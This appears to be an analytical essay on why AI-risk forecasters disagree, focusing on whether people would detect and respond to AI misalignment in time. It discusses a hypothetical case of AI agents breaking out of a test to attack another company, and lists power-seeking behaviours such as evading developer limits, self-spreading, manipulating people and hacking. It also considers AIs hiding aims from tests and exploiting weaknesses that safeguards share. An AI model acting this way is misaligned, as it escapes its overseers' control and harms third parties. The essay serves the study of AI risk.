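Investigators could check what the agents had been told about the limits of the test, whether they had seen evidence that the target was real, and whether they tried to hide what they did. They could also read any reasoning the agents wrote down. An agent that openly reasons about its score is probably not carrying out a careful plan to deceive people, though finding no suspicious reasoning wouldn't prove much.

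People who blame poor containment are, in effect, saying that the sign is common in safe worlds too. Leo thought a sign would appear in 50% of dangerous worlds and only 5% of safe ones, so seeing one raised his estimate of danger from 1% to about 9%. If barriers fail so often that attacks like this would happen in 60% of dangerous worlds and 40% of safe ones, his estimate should rise only to 1.5%.

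That would be a reason to worry less about this incident, but not to worry less about the developer. If the developer's barriers often fail with harmless agents, they could also fail with dangerous ones.

### How long it takes to recognise an incident

Even a clear sign is useful only if someone understands it soon enough. Here are three invented versions of the same attack:

| Who notices first | When the developer learns that its agents did it |
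|---|---|
| The developer's own monitors | 1 day after the attack begins |
| The company under attack | 9 days |
| A reviewer checking old test records | 120 days |

If the agents needed 30 days to do something irreversible, the developer would have 29 days left to respond in the first case and 21 in the second. In the third, it would be three months too late.

The second case also shows that recognition can have two parts, detecting the attack and tracing it to an AI. The company under attack may detect the break-in within hours but assume a criminal did it. Only the developer has the records that would show its agents were responsible, and it may have no reason to check them until the victim announces the attack. Better monitoring by the developer would therefore shorten the delay much more than better monitoring by the victim.

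The incidents we know about will make such delays look shorter than they usually are. Suppose that an attack happens on the first day of every month from January to June, and that developers recognise three of the six within a week but take a year to recognise each of the others. At the end of June, only those three will be known, and their average delay will be less than a week, while the average for all six is about six months.

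A long delay should also change how Maria reacts. A sign slightly reassured her because she thought catastrophe would follow in only 20% of dangerous worlds that had one. If she learns that nobody recognised the sign for four months, she may decide that 20% is too low. If she raises it above 22%, the incident leaves her more worried than she was before it.

So two people who agree about what an attack means could still react differently if one has read only the first news report and the other has read the later investigation, though this disagreement, at least, is easy to fix.

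### The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI

Another of the study's ten-minute questions was about an AI whose developers try to shut it down after it seeks power. The median concerned participant put the chance of a "yes" by 2030 at 30%, and the median skeptic put it at 5%. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 30% after a "yes" and 17.78% after a "no". The skeptics' median forecasts were 0.20% and 0.12%.

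The concerned group's median is much higher after a "yes", even though a "yes" would mean that the developers had noticed the behaviour and tried to stop it. Perhaps its members thought that a developer would give up an expensive system only after seeing something very bad, or that other developers would be less careful.

For a "yes", the developers must try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $10 million to develop. They can do this voluntarily or because a regulator makes them. The system must first have shown at least one of seven behaviours without being directed to:

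1. It acquires a large amount of computing power.
2. It opens or takes over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet.
3. It tries to manipulate people into acting on its behalf.
4. It gets into the control system of infrastructure or a factory.
5. It acquires, seizes or interferes with weapons.
6. It takes steps to spread itself, or to get around limits that its developers or users impose.
7. It hacks or carries out a cyberattack.

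The attack on another company would probably satisfy the seventh item, and perhaps the sixth if the agents deliberately broke out of the test environment. The main doubt is whether they acted autonomously, since the developer had asked them to break into something. An agent should count if it chooses a new target against its instructions, but not if it attacks only its assigned target.

The $10 million cost threshold is unlikely to matter for a leading model, since even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest training run by 2024 to cost more than three times as much. But a smaller model might fall below the threshold and could still do a lot of damage.

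Whether the developer's response counts is less clear:

| What the developer does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the model, or permanently disables it | Yes |
| Stops the agents, then runs the same model with stronger barriers | Doubtful |
| Pauses the model's training and later resumes it | Doubtful |
| Cancels the model's public release but keeps using it internally | No |
| Replaces the model a year later with a better one and switches it off | Yes, if we read the question literally |

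The question requires only that the shutdown come after the power-seeking behaviour, not because of it, so the last answer fits the wording even though it seems absurd. Companies regularly replace old models, so on this reading a "yes" by 2030 would be very likely, and we would learn almost nothing from it.

If stopping the agents for a few days is enough for a "yes", one attack like the one described here would probably lead to a "yes", and both groups' probabilities look too low. A "yes" is much less likely if the developer has to give up the model permanently, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it has a strong reason to repair it instead, even after recognising that it has sought power.

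## Whether people would act on a warning soon enough

After people recognise that an AI system is dangerous, its developer still has to act to stop it, and developers of similar systems may have to act too. Many skeptics in the 2023 study expected people to act in time. Hank thought that if AI systems increasingly harmed people or threatened their power, people would try to shut them down. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their main disagreement with the other group, Blake said it was about how humanity would react. Blake thought the concerned group underestimated people's collective instinct for self-preservation.

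None of the concerned participants named the policy response as their main disagreement. They may have expected a good response, or thought even a good one would fail to solve the problem. Their arguments about AI companies fit the second explanation better.

### Whether imperfect safeguards are enough

James, a skeptic, complained that AI experts underestimate both how many guardrails there will be and "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails".

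Simple arithmetic supports James. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which would stop 80% of dangerous failures. If the safeguards fail independently, only 0.8% of dangerous failures will get past all three.

It is reasonable to assume that safeguards fail independently in many accidents, but less so when a system plans around its overseers, because such a system would look for a weakness that all the safeguards share. If whatever gets past the first safeguard also gets past the other two, three safeguards are no better than one, and 20% of failures get through. James's argument is therefore strongest for the clumsy, visible kind of misalignment that skeptics mostly expected.

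Stella, in the concerned group, objected for a different reason, expecting somebody to eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal with no limits. Guardrails on other systems would not help then, because a system whose safety depends on its limited abilities could not stop the dangerous one.

Kim, a skeptic, thought we would have other advanced AIs to defend us. Stella considered this one of the skeptics' better arguments. If progress is smooth, there may be many AI systems of nearly equal ability, and they could have their own reasons to uphold the existing social and economic order. This would not protect people if the systems all shared the same fault, which could happen if developers trained them in similar ways.

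### Competition between developers

Riley, in the concerned group, saw strong economic, political and academic incentives to keep making AI more capable whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Zoe thought countries would find it harder to agree on safety measures if people expected AI to be very valuable, since access to the best models could give them a strategic advantage. Teshi called the leading AI companies reckless and said they neglected straightforward precautions, though Teshi thought even those precautions would not be enough.

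Competition matters because one careful developer may not be enough. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of responding properly to a warning. If they decide independently, the chance that all five respond properly is only about 59%. A law that applies to all of them, or an agreement they keep, could make that much more likely.

The concerned group's forecasts about war are consistent with this worry. Its median member gave an 11.5% chance that at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would be formally at war for a year or more by 2030. The group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 40% if that happened and about 19% if it didn't. Countries at war would have less reason to slow down and be less able to check on each other. But war might also raise the risk by encouraging armies to use AI in weapons,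 so these ten-minute forecasts don't measure the effect of competition alone.

One skeptic came to think that a military AI race might not add much risk, because military systems kept separate from the rest of the world could act as a barrier if a misaligned AI elsewhere tried to seize power. This is possible, but it assumes that the military systems are themselves under control.

People might also keep a dangerous system running because they need it. Another skeptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people could not live without it and would be less likely to keep it out of places where it could do harm.

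### How long people would have to respond

A law that takes two years to pass and another year to come into force would arrive in time if the danger takes a decade to develop, but too late if catastrophe follows six months after the first sign.

James expected that it would take a long time for anyone to build superintelligent AI, then some time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to kill everyone. The second delay is the least convincing, since misalignment that arises in training would be there from the system's first day.

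Blake doubted that a hostile AI would be in a hurry. If it were effectively immortal, it could sterilise humanity slowly instead of killing everyone within a human lifetime. A moderator replied that people who had built one powerful AI could build another that would compete with the first, so the first might have good reason to remove the threat quickly.

The moderator's argument seems stronger, at least for an AI that wants as much control as possible. Blake's slow attack would give people more time to respond once they noticed it, but they might take much longer to notice.

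### What each group expected governments to do

Participants forecast several kinds of regulation. The table shows the two groups' medians, and how each measure would change the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe:

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Skeptics: chance of "yes" | Concerned: catastrophe if "yes" | Concerned: catastrophe if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
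| At least four of 12 US policy ideas, ten minutes | 65% | 15% | 20% | 22.86% |
| At least five of the 12, one hour | 36% | 50% | 18% | 27.77% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22.22% |
| An enforced international pause of six months or more | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.75% |

Luke Muehlhauser published the 12 policy ideas on Open Philanthropy's website in April 2023. They include compulsory testing, licences for developers of the most advanced models, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. The intergovernmental body would need a budget of at least $20 million and both the United States and China as members. It would promote safety standards and check that members followed them. Leaders of alignment organisations would also have to agree that the body's leaders understood the risk.

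The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe hardly depends on any of this. It stays between 0.09% and 0.14% whatever governments do.

The two groups' medians differed by 70 points on compulsory testing, more than on any other question in the study. It seems puzzling at first that the concerned group expected far more regulation than the skeptics did, yet also thought catastrophe far more likely.

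The one-hour forecasts partly resolve the puzzle, because in them the skeptics expected more regulation than the concerned group did. The researchers had made the question harder by requiring five policies instead of four, and by requiring that the federal government had formally implemented them. This could explain why the concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%. It should have lowered the skeptics' median too, but theirs rose from 15% to 50%, so the 15% was not a settled view. The skeptics may have thought more carefully about what governments do, or the news that spring may have persuaded them that regulation was coming.

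The wording also allows a "yes" without much lasting regulation. An executive order, which a later president could withdraw, counts as evidence that the government has implemented a policy. Someone who reads the question literally could even count a rule that the government adopted in 2026 and repealed in 2028.

### Why the concerned group expected regulation and still worried

If participants were certain that the four policies were coming, the forecast would fall by only one point, from about 21% to 20%, partly because people who expect a policy have already taken it into account. The forecast already includes most of the policies' benefit if the median concerned participant gives them a 65% chance.

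The table suggests another reason. The concerned group mostly expected the measures it thought would help least. Its median member gave compulsory testing an 80% chance and thought it would make no difference to the risk. A pause would cut the group's median forecast of the risk by more than half, but the group gave it only a 5% chance. The other three measures fall between these two in both likelihood and effect. So the group could expect governments to do quite a lot without expecting it to be enough.

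Mandatory testing could easily make no difference. A law might let developers choose their own tests, or require them to publish the results without giving anyone the power to block a release. A test can also miss a system that hides its aims.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a law regulating AI could reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI has developed in worrying ways.

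Another of the study's questions roughly tests this explanation. It asked whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 poll. Such a result would show that people are worried but wouldn't protect them. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25% if the answer was "yes" and 20.53% if it was "no", so its members apparently saw public alarm as a bad sign. But their median forecast would be lower after each of the last four measures in the table. Every concerned participant who answered the ten-minute question about the 12 ideas would be less worried if governments adopted four of them.

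The group therefore seems to have expected the benefits of regulation to outweigh the bad news it might signal. That bad news could explain why some measures had small effects, but it can't be the main reason for the group's high forecasts.

Skeptics could think regulation by 2030 is unlikely and still think governments would act firmly if they ever had to. If people regulate mainly in response to harm, as Hank's argument suggests, someone who expects little harm by 2030 should expect little regulation by then. The median skeptic gave a large AI disaster by 2030 only a 3% chance.

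### Why regulation was a divergent crux

The ten-minute question about the 12 policy ideas was one of the study's strongest divergent cruxes, with its answer expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by 7.10%. The forecasts don't support reading this as a disagreement about whether regulation works. Nobody in the concerned group thought the policies would make catastrophe more likely, and the median skeptic's forecast would not change.

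The widening comes mainly from the way the researchers combined the groups' probabilities. We can see this from the group medians, although they don't belong to one actual pair. The concerned group's 65% and the skeptics' 15% give a compromise probability of about 36%. The gap between the groups would be 19.9 points after a "yes" and 22.76 after a "no", so the expected gap is

0.364 × 19.9 + 0.636 × 22.76 ≈ 21.7 percentage points.

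The gap before the answer is about 20.9 points if we take the concerned group's forecast to be the 21% that its other answers imply. So the expected gap grows by about 0.8 points, or 4%. (The study's own calculation gives a larger figure.)

The compromise gives a "no" more weight than the concerned group would, as it does on the question about dangerous-capability tests. A "no" on this question would make the group more worried, although a "no" on the tests question would reassure it.

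The one-hour version lets us check this explanation. In that version, the skeptics thought the policies more likely than the concerned group did, and the compromise is about 43%, compared with the concerned group's own 36%. Using the higher figure gives more weight to the reassuring outcome, so the gap should shrink slightly. For the median pair in the study, it shrinks by 0.05%, which is practically zero, but the large widening no longer appears.

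### What the spring of 2023 changed

The concerned participants' real reactions to policy were sometimes larger than these forecasts would suggest. Of the six who lowered their forecasts during the study, three gave reasons connected with the public and political response:

- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and many leading figures in AI had signed a statement about the risk. This participant thought that coordination and a slowdown in research had become more likely.
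- One went from 25% to 20% because relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected.
- One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in the original forecast. It now seemed somewhat likely that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

The first of these, a public statement, contributed to a 30-point fall even though it binds nobody. In the group's median forecasts, an enforced international pause would produce a fall of only about 12 points.

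These reactions can be consistent. Each forecasting question was about one measure, while a change in public opinion could make many measures more likely at once. The participants who reacted strongly may also not have been typical of the group. Still, if several people found that policy news affected them more than they had predicted, we should be careful with forecasts, including the skeptics', in which policy makes almost no difference.

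The third participant's explanation, unlike the first two, doesn't depend on any new event. A forecaster who leaves out regulation in effect sets *a*, the chance of an adequate response in the earlier formula, too low. We can't tell how many others did the same.

One skeptic also cited regulation as a reason for lowering their forecast, which ended at 2%. They expected new restrictions to hold back the open-source research behind recent advances, causing the technology to stagnate. On this view, regulation reduces the risk by preventing dangerous systems from being built, even if it doesn't help people respond to a warning. But it could also make faults harder to find, because outside researchers would have fewer models to examine.

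### Powerful AI that people choose not to use

The groups disagreed more clearly about whether people would refrain from widely deploying powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of the areas that matter to the economy. In a survey about outcomes by 2100, the median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI, but people would not deploy it widely and it would not cause extinction. The median concerned participant gave this outcome a 4% chance.

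Both groups thought that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The skeptics' median chance that nobody would develop it was 10%, and the concerned group's was 12%. Dividing the medians suggests that, if powerful AI were developed, the skeptics saw a nearly 25% chance that people would hold back, and the concerned group about a 5% chance.

Not all of this restraint would be a response to danger, since the outcome includes systems that cost too much to deploy as well as coordinated decisions. The skeptics also disagreed among themselves, and the middle half of their forecasts includes the concerned group's 4%.

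This difference seems to have only a small effect on the final forecasts. If the median skeptic adopted the concerned group's view of deployment, their probability that people would widely use powerful AI, if it were developed, would rise from roughly 77% to 95%. If the risk rose in proportion, the skeptics' final median of 0.12% would become about 0.15%. A system can also do harm without wide deployment if its developer uses it internally and loses control of it.

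### Binding responses and voluntary ones

To see what a real response would tell us, consider again the invented developer whose AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Several things might follow:

| Response | Who could hold the developer to it? |
|---|---|
| The developer pauses training of its best model | Nobody |
| The leading developers sign a pledge to admit outside inspectors | Nobody, though breaking the pledge could damage their reputations |
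| A president orders officials to require tests | Officials, as far as existing law allows and until a president withdraws the order |
| Lawmakers require safeguards and set fines | Regulators and courts, once the law is in force |
| Governments agree to an enforced pause | The governments that joined |

A voluntary response is still useful because it can be fast. The developer can stop a training run the same afternoon it sees a warning, while a law may take years. If the time between the warning and irreversible harm is short, a voluntary response may be the only one that comes soon enough.

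But a pause alone does little to show which group is right, because both could expect one. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer will pause after the attack, and a concerned person thinks the chance is 60%. An observer who began undecided between them should be only 60% confident that the skeptic is right after seeing the pause.

The observer should learn more from how the pause ends. Suppose the skeptic gives a 70% chance that the developer will stay paused until outside testers confirm the fault is fixed, and the concerned person gives 10%. If the developer waits, the undecided observer should move to about 88% in favour of the skeptic. If it resumes early, the observer should move to 25%. Knowing why the developer resumed would help, since restarting after a successful repair is very different from restarting because a competitor is catching up.

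A binding law avoids this weakness, but it may come into force only after several more generations of models, and it applies only to developers in its jurisdiction. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that by 2030 at least one of the four leading AI labs would be in a non-democratic country, and the concerned group gave 10%. If that happened, American or European regulators might have little influence over one of the companies whose response matters most.

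A binding law can also be inadequate. If it requires developers to report an attack within a month but gives nobody the power to stop a model, regulators will learn of the danger sooner but will still depend on the developer to act.

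## How much of the gap beliefs about detection can explain

Suppose AI experts and superforecasters disagreed only about how often people would fail to catch dangerous misalignment in time. Their forecasts of extinction would then differ by the same factor as their estimates of that failure rate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so their estimates of the failure rate would have to differ about eightfold. For example, the experts might expect people to miss 40% of dangerous cases, and the superforecasters might expect them to miss 5%.

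Both beliefs are reasonable, so a disagreement about detection could account for the whole 2022 gap. Detection here includes noticing a sign, understanding it and responding soon enough. But this is only arithmetic on the published medians, and it assumes that both forecasts are entirely about misalignment. If each included 0.2 percentage points for people misusing AI, the miss rates would have to differ by a factor of almost 16 to explain the gap.

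The 2023 gap is much harder to explain by beliefs about detection. The final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, a factor of about 167 apart. For these beliefs to explain the whole gap, the skeptics would have to be 99.4% sure that people would catch a given case, even if the concerned group thought people would miss every one. If the concerned group thought people would miss 40%, the skeptics would have to be nearly 99.8% sure, and each of the three steps in detection would have to work more than 99.9% of the time. The means are closer, at 23.8% and 0.46%, but still differ by a factor of about 52.

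The skeptics did not sound that confident. Blake, a skeptic, told Wesley, from the concerned group, on a call that present safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Blake expected the result to be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley agreed about the safeguards but could not understand how Blake still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake's low forecast must have rested largely on something other than confidence in safeguards.

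Other skeptics did count on people to respond to the risk. James described a "warning paradox", in which worry about AI makes a serious response more likely, and gave a low forecast partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high. James admitted that it was perhaps unwise to be more confident than those researchers that they would make progress.

### Why no single percentage answers the question

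A factor of 167 can come from several moderate disagreements. Suppose a concerned participant at 20% and a skeptic at 0.12% disagree about five things, one of which is detection, and all five contribute equally to the gap. Their estimates for each then have to differ by a factor of only 2.8, such as 28% against 10%.

If the concerned participant adopted the skeptic's view of detection, their probability would fall from 20% to about 7%, closing 64% of the gap in percentage points. If the skeptic adopted the concerned participant's view instead, their probability would rise from 0.12% to 0.33%, closing only 1% of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, detection explains a fifth of the gap whichever of them changes their mind. Ratios are therefore the fairest way to compare detection with other explanations, though they make differences between very small probabilities look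 important.

The question about dangerous-capability tests, the study's best convergent crux, would narrow the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. That figure measures how much the answer to one question is expected to settle by 2030, not how much of the gap detection explains. For example, two engineers might disagree about whether a bridge will stand for 80 years only because they disagree about how fast its cables will rust. An inspection after seven years might settle 5% of their disagreement, even though rust explains all of it.

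The figure also varies a lot between pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, from the concerned group. We also can't add up the results for different questions, because the researchers did not ask participants what they would think if several questions came out a particular way.

### Extinction with and without people in charge

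A survey from the 2023 study gives better evidence. Participants divided the possible outcomes by 2100 according to what happened and whether people had intended it. These are some of the medians, with ratios that Rosenberg and colleagues calculated before rounding:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
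| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half without extinction | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| AI makes life very bad without people directing it to | 1% | 2.5% | 0.4 |

If people use AI to cause extinction, the AI may be doing what they want, so there may be no misalignment to catch. Superforecasters and AI experts still differ by a factor of 18 on how likely this is, so some of their disagreement must come from other beliefs, such as how soon AI will be powerful enough or how hard it is to kill everyone.

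If those other beliefs affect all three kinds of extinction equally, we can divide them out. That leaves a factor of about 45 for intentional extinction by AI and about 17 for unintentional extinction. So beliefs about AI outside human control seem to matter a great deal. But these factors also reflect beliefs about whether an AI would have dangerous aims, so beliefs about detection account for only part of them.

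The comparison is rough. Few people want to kill everyone, which limits the forecasts for misuse whatever the forecasters think about AI. The skeptics may also have expected governments to notice and stop a human plot. If so, the factor of 18 already reflects some confidence in detection.

The last row of the table is surprising because the skeptics thought AI was more likely to cause a "very bad" outcome without human direction than the concerned group did. "Very bad" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

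The concerned group puts a total probability of 16% on the three outcomes in which AI does grave harm without human direction, and the skeptics put about 2.5% on them, so the totals differ by a factor of only about six. Extinction makes up about 94% of the concerned group's total but about 1% of the skeptics'. The groups therefore disagree much less about whether AI will do such harm than about whether the harm will amount to extinction.

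The skeptics can't have been almost certain that people would prevent every serious failure, even though adding medians isn't strictly valid and life could become very bad through gradual social changes unrelated to misalignment. They may have been more confident that people would stop a failure before it killed everybody, which also counts as catching misalignment in time.

### When AI would become powerful enough

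Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so the skeptics evidently expected AI's dominance to come centuries after that. They argued that some important tasks may continue to need humans, as with self-driving cars. They also argued that physical work may be harder for machines than reasoning, and that an AI needs physical abilities to gain control over resources. Quentin, from the concerned group, replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing the physical work.

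The survey gives some support to the idea that the groups disagree mainly about timing. It asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and very low well-being:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

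Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%, a small difference. But the skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. Most of the later 12% and 20% may also be for outcomes that people survive. So we can't conclude that the skeptics expected the same catastrophe as the concerned group but at a later date.

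James came closer to saying this and would have viewed the risk in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century substantially differently. The 2022 tournament suggests that timing explains less of the gap. When participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts fell only from about nine to six. But AGI could arrive long before AI became as dominant as the skeptics expected it to be in 2450.

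If dangerous AI systems arrive later, the risk by 2100 falls in two ways. They may not exist by then, so there would be nothing to catch. People would also have longer to practise on weaker systems, so they might catch more of the dangerous ones.

Suppose one person gives dangerous AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and another gives it 10%. If they agree about everything else, their forecasts differ by a factor of eight because of timing. If the second person also thinks that slower progress would halve the miss rate, the forecasts differ by a factor of 16. We could credit the extra factor of two to timing or to detection, but a survey that asked only for dates would not measure it.

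### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Gus, a skeptic, thought that an all-out nuclear war with present weapons would be highly likely to kill 60% of people but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire, also a skeptic, gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike pointed out that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas and produce their own food.

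We can use the forecasts to estimate how much these arguments matter. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, which differ by a factor of 32 instead of 167. So the difficulty of killing the remaining people and humanity's chances of recovery might together account for a factor of about five. In percentage points, though, the gap is wider for the lesser disaster, at 31 instead of 20.

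Some of this difficulty also depends on detection. Ike thought that news would travel fast enough for some people to isolate themselves, and that armies and intelligence agencies would fight back. Both require someone to notice the attack in time.

Pascal, in the concerned group, imagined an AI winning enough public support to guide the world's development until hardly anyone lived out of its reach, and it would know exactly where those few people were. A remote place like Iqaluit would still be a good place to hide if people discovered the plan early, but it might offer very little protection if they had welcomed the plan for decades.

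### Whether an AI would have a reason to do it

Skeptics also doubted that dangerous aims were likely. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but wouldn't try to hunt down everywhere on Earth. Riley replied that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people probably wouldn't care about sparing the rest. It might kill them while taking their energy and materials, or as a side effect of huge building projects.

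One skeptic fully expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power but was not very worried, because such an AI would have learned from human data and developed from earlier systems with human values. Someone who thinks this can give a low forecast without being confident that people could notice or prevent a takeover.

Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15% and thought some other skeptics would consider that high. Gus's forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.5%. If all of that risk came from such AIs, raising the 15% to 100% would raise the forecast to only about 3.3%. So Gus's belief that dangerous goals are rare explains a good part of the low forecast, but without it a large gap would remain between Gus and the median concerned participant.

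This rival explanation overlaps with beliefs about detection. If developers find faults in weak systems and learn how to avoid them, fewer powerful systems should have dangerous aims. Someone who expects this will report a low *m*, the chance that misalignment arises, because they are confident in detection.

### Long arguments and base rates

Teshi, in the concerned group, noticed that skeptics listed the events that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same for the events that would have to happen for humanity to survive.

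A forecast can depend heavily on whether the forecaster starts by asking what extinction requires or what survival requires. If extinction requires four events and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. If survival requires three events and each has a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%. I invented these probabilities, and none of them seems extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' final medians.

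Both methods give the same answer if the lists are complete and each probability takes the earlier events into account. But people can easily forget that the events have common causes, or that things can go wrong in more than one way. Detection appears in both lists, as "people fail to notice" in one and "people notice in time" in the other. A person might give 20% to the first and 93% to the second without realising that the two should add up to 100%.

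One skeptic with an existing forecast of 0.2% answered a series of questions based on Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI risk. Multiplying the answers gave a probability about a hundredth of that forecast. The skeptic then halved the forecast to 0.1%, which was still about 50 times the product. They had been raising their forecast partly because they thought the distant future was too uncertain to justify such a tiny number. So multiplication helped lower the forecast, but even this skeptic didn't fully trust it.

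The groups also chose different comparisons. Skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of extinctions caused by early humans was less bleak than expected.

On their call, Wesley asked Blake to imagine that a much more intelligent alien species had arrived on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. Wesley wanted to know whether Blake doubted that AI could create a similar situation this century or thought humans would survive it. Blake didn't rule out either possibility. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for many outcomes nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why humans should be fine in nearly all of them.

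The disagreement about detection might be the most important one, but it is hard to measure on its own. A person who generally trusts the world to cope with problems will give reassuring answers about timing, goals and detection. Asking about each separately could make one general attitude look like several independent reasons.

### General pessimism about risk

The similar gap on nuclear war suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from general pessimism, and forecasts about pathogens suggest the same. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) used the 2022 tournament's forecasts to estimate the harm new biotechnology might do. By Clancy's estimates, the domain experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters', and 140 times the annual risk of extinction.

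The factor of 140 depends on Clancy's model for turning the forecasts into annual risks, so it isn't directly comparable to the eightfold gap on AI. The tournament's own medians are easier to compare. The experts gave an 8.14% chance that, by 2100, a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and the superforecasters gave 3.62%. For an engineered pathogen, the figures were 10.25% and 4%.

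On the question about natural pathogens, the experts' median was more than twice the superforecasters', even though a natural pathogen has no aims to hide. Their median for an AI catastrophe was between five and six times as high. This suggests that general pessimism might explain a factor of about two. However, the AI question required the deaths of 10% of humanity, and the groups tend to differ more about more severe events.

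General pessimism seems a poorer explanation of the 2023 gap. The concerned group gave a 38% chance that people would have powerful AI by 2100 and rate their lives above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave 13.5%. Wesley also denied starting with a gloomy view of humanity's prospects and then settling on AI as the cause. The concerned group expected more extreme outcomes, both good and bad, which fits a belief that AI will be extremely powerful better than it fits a gloomy temperament.

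### Surveys of AI experts and public arguments

People may worry less when they don't know the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI or machine learning and found that those least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

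We can't tell from the survey whether reading about AI safety makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Familiarity with the safety arguments also can't explain much of the 2023 gap, since the skeptics studied those arguments at length and hardly changed their forecasts.

Field's results on control are more relevant here. About 35% of participants agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers averaged 1.29. Participants who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

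People who trusted an off switch tended to be less concerned about AI, as we would expect if confidence in the response to misalignment mattered. But they also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals, and someone who believes that would see less need for an off switch. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship.

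In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare opposing ones. The guests' disagreements about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from disputes over present facts.

Their example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people can manage the risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. The two agreed that human extinction was unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but disagreed about how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from failures.

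LeCun expected defences to develop along with the dangers. For example, a personal AI assistant might block manipulative messages as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thought permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. They disagreed more about responding to failures than about noticing them, since people could recognise a failure at once and still be unable to recover from it.

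Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said, and we can't assume that superforecasters disagree with AI experts for the same reasons as those guests. For about three quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. The method also doesn't show how much any disagreement changes a person's forecast.

### Where superforecasters part from Carlsmith

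Good Judgment, a forecasting company, took a more direct approach by asking superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise in Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power and permanently take it from humanity by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
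|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
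| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, including that powerful AI would be possible by 2070 and that alignment would be difficult. Doubts about either of these therefore can't explain their lower overall forecast.

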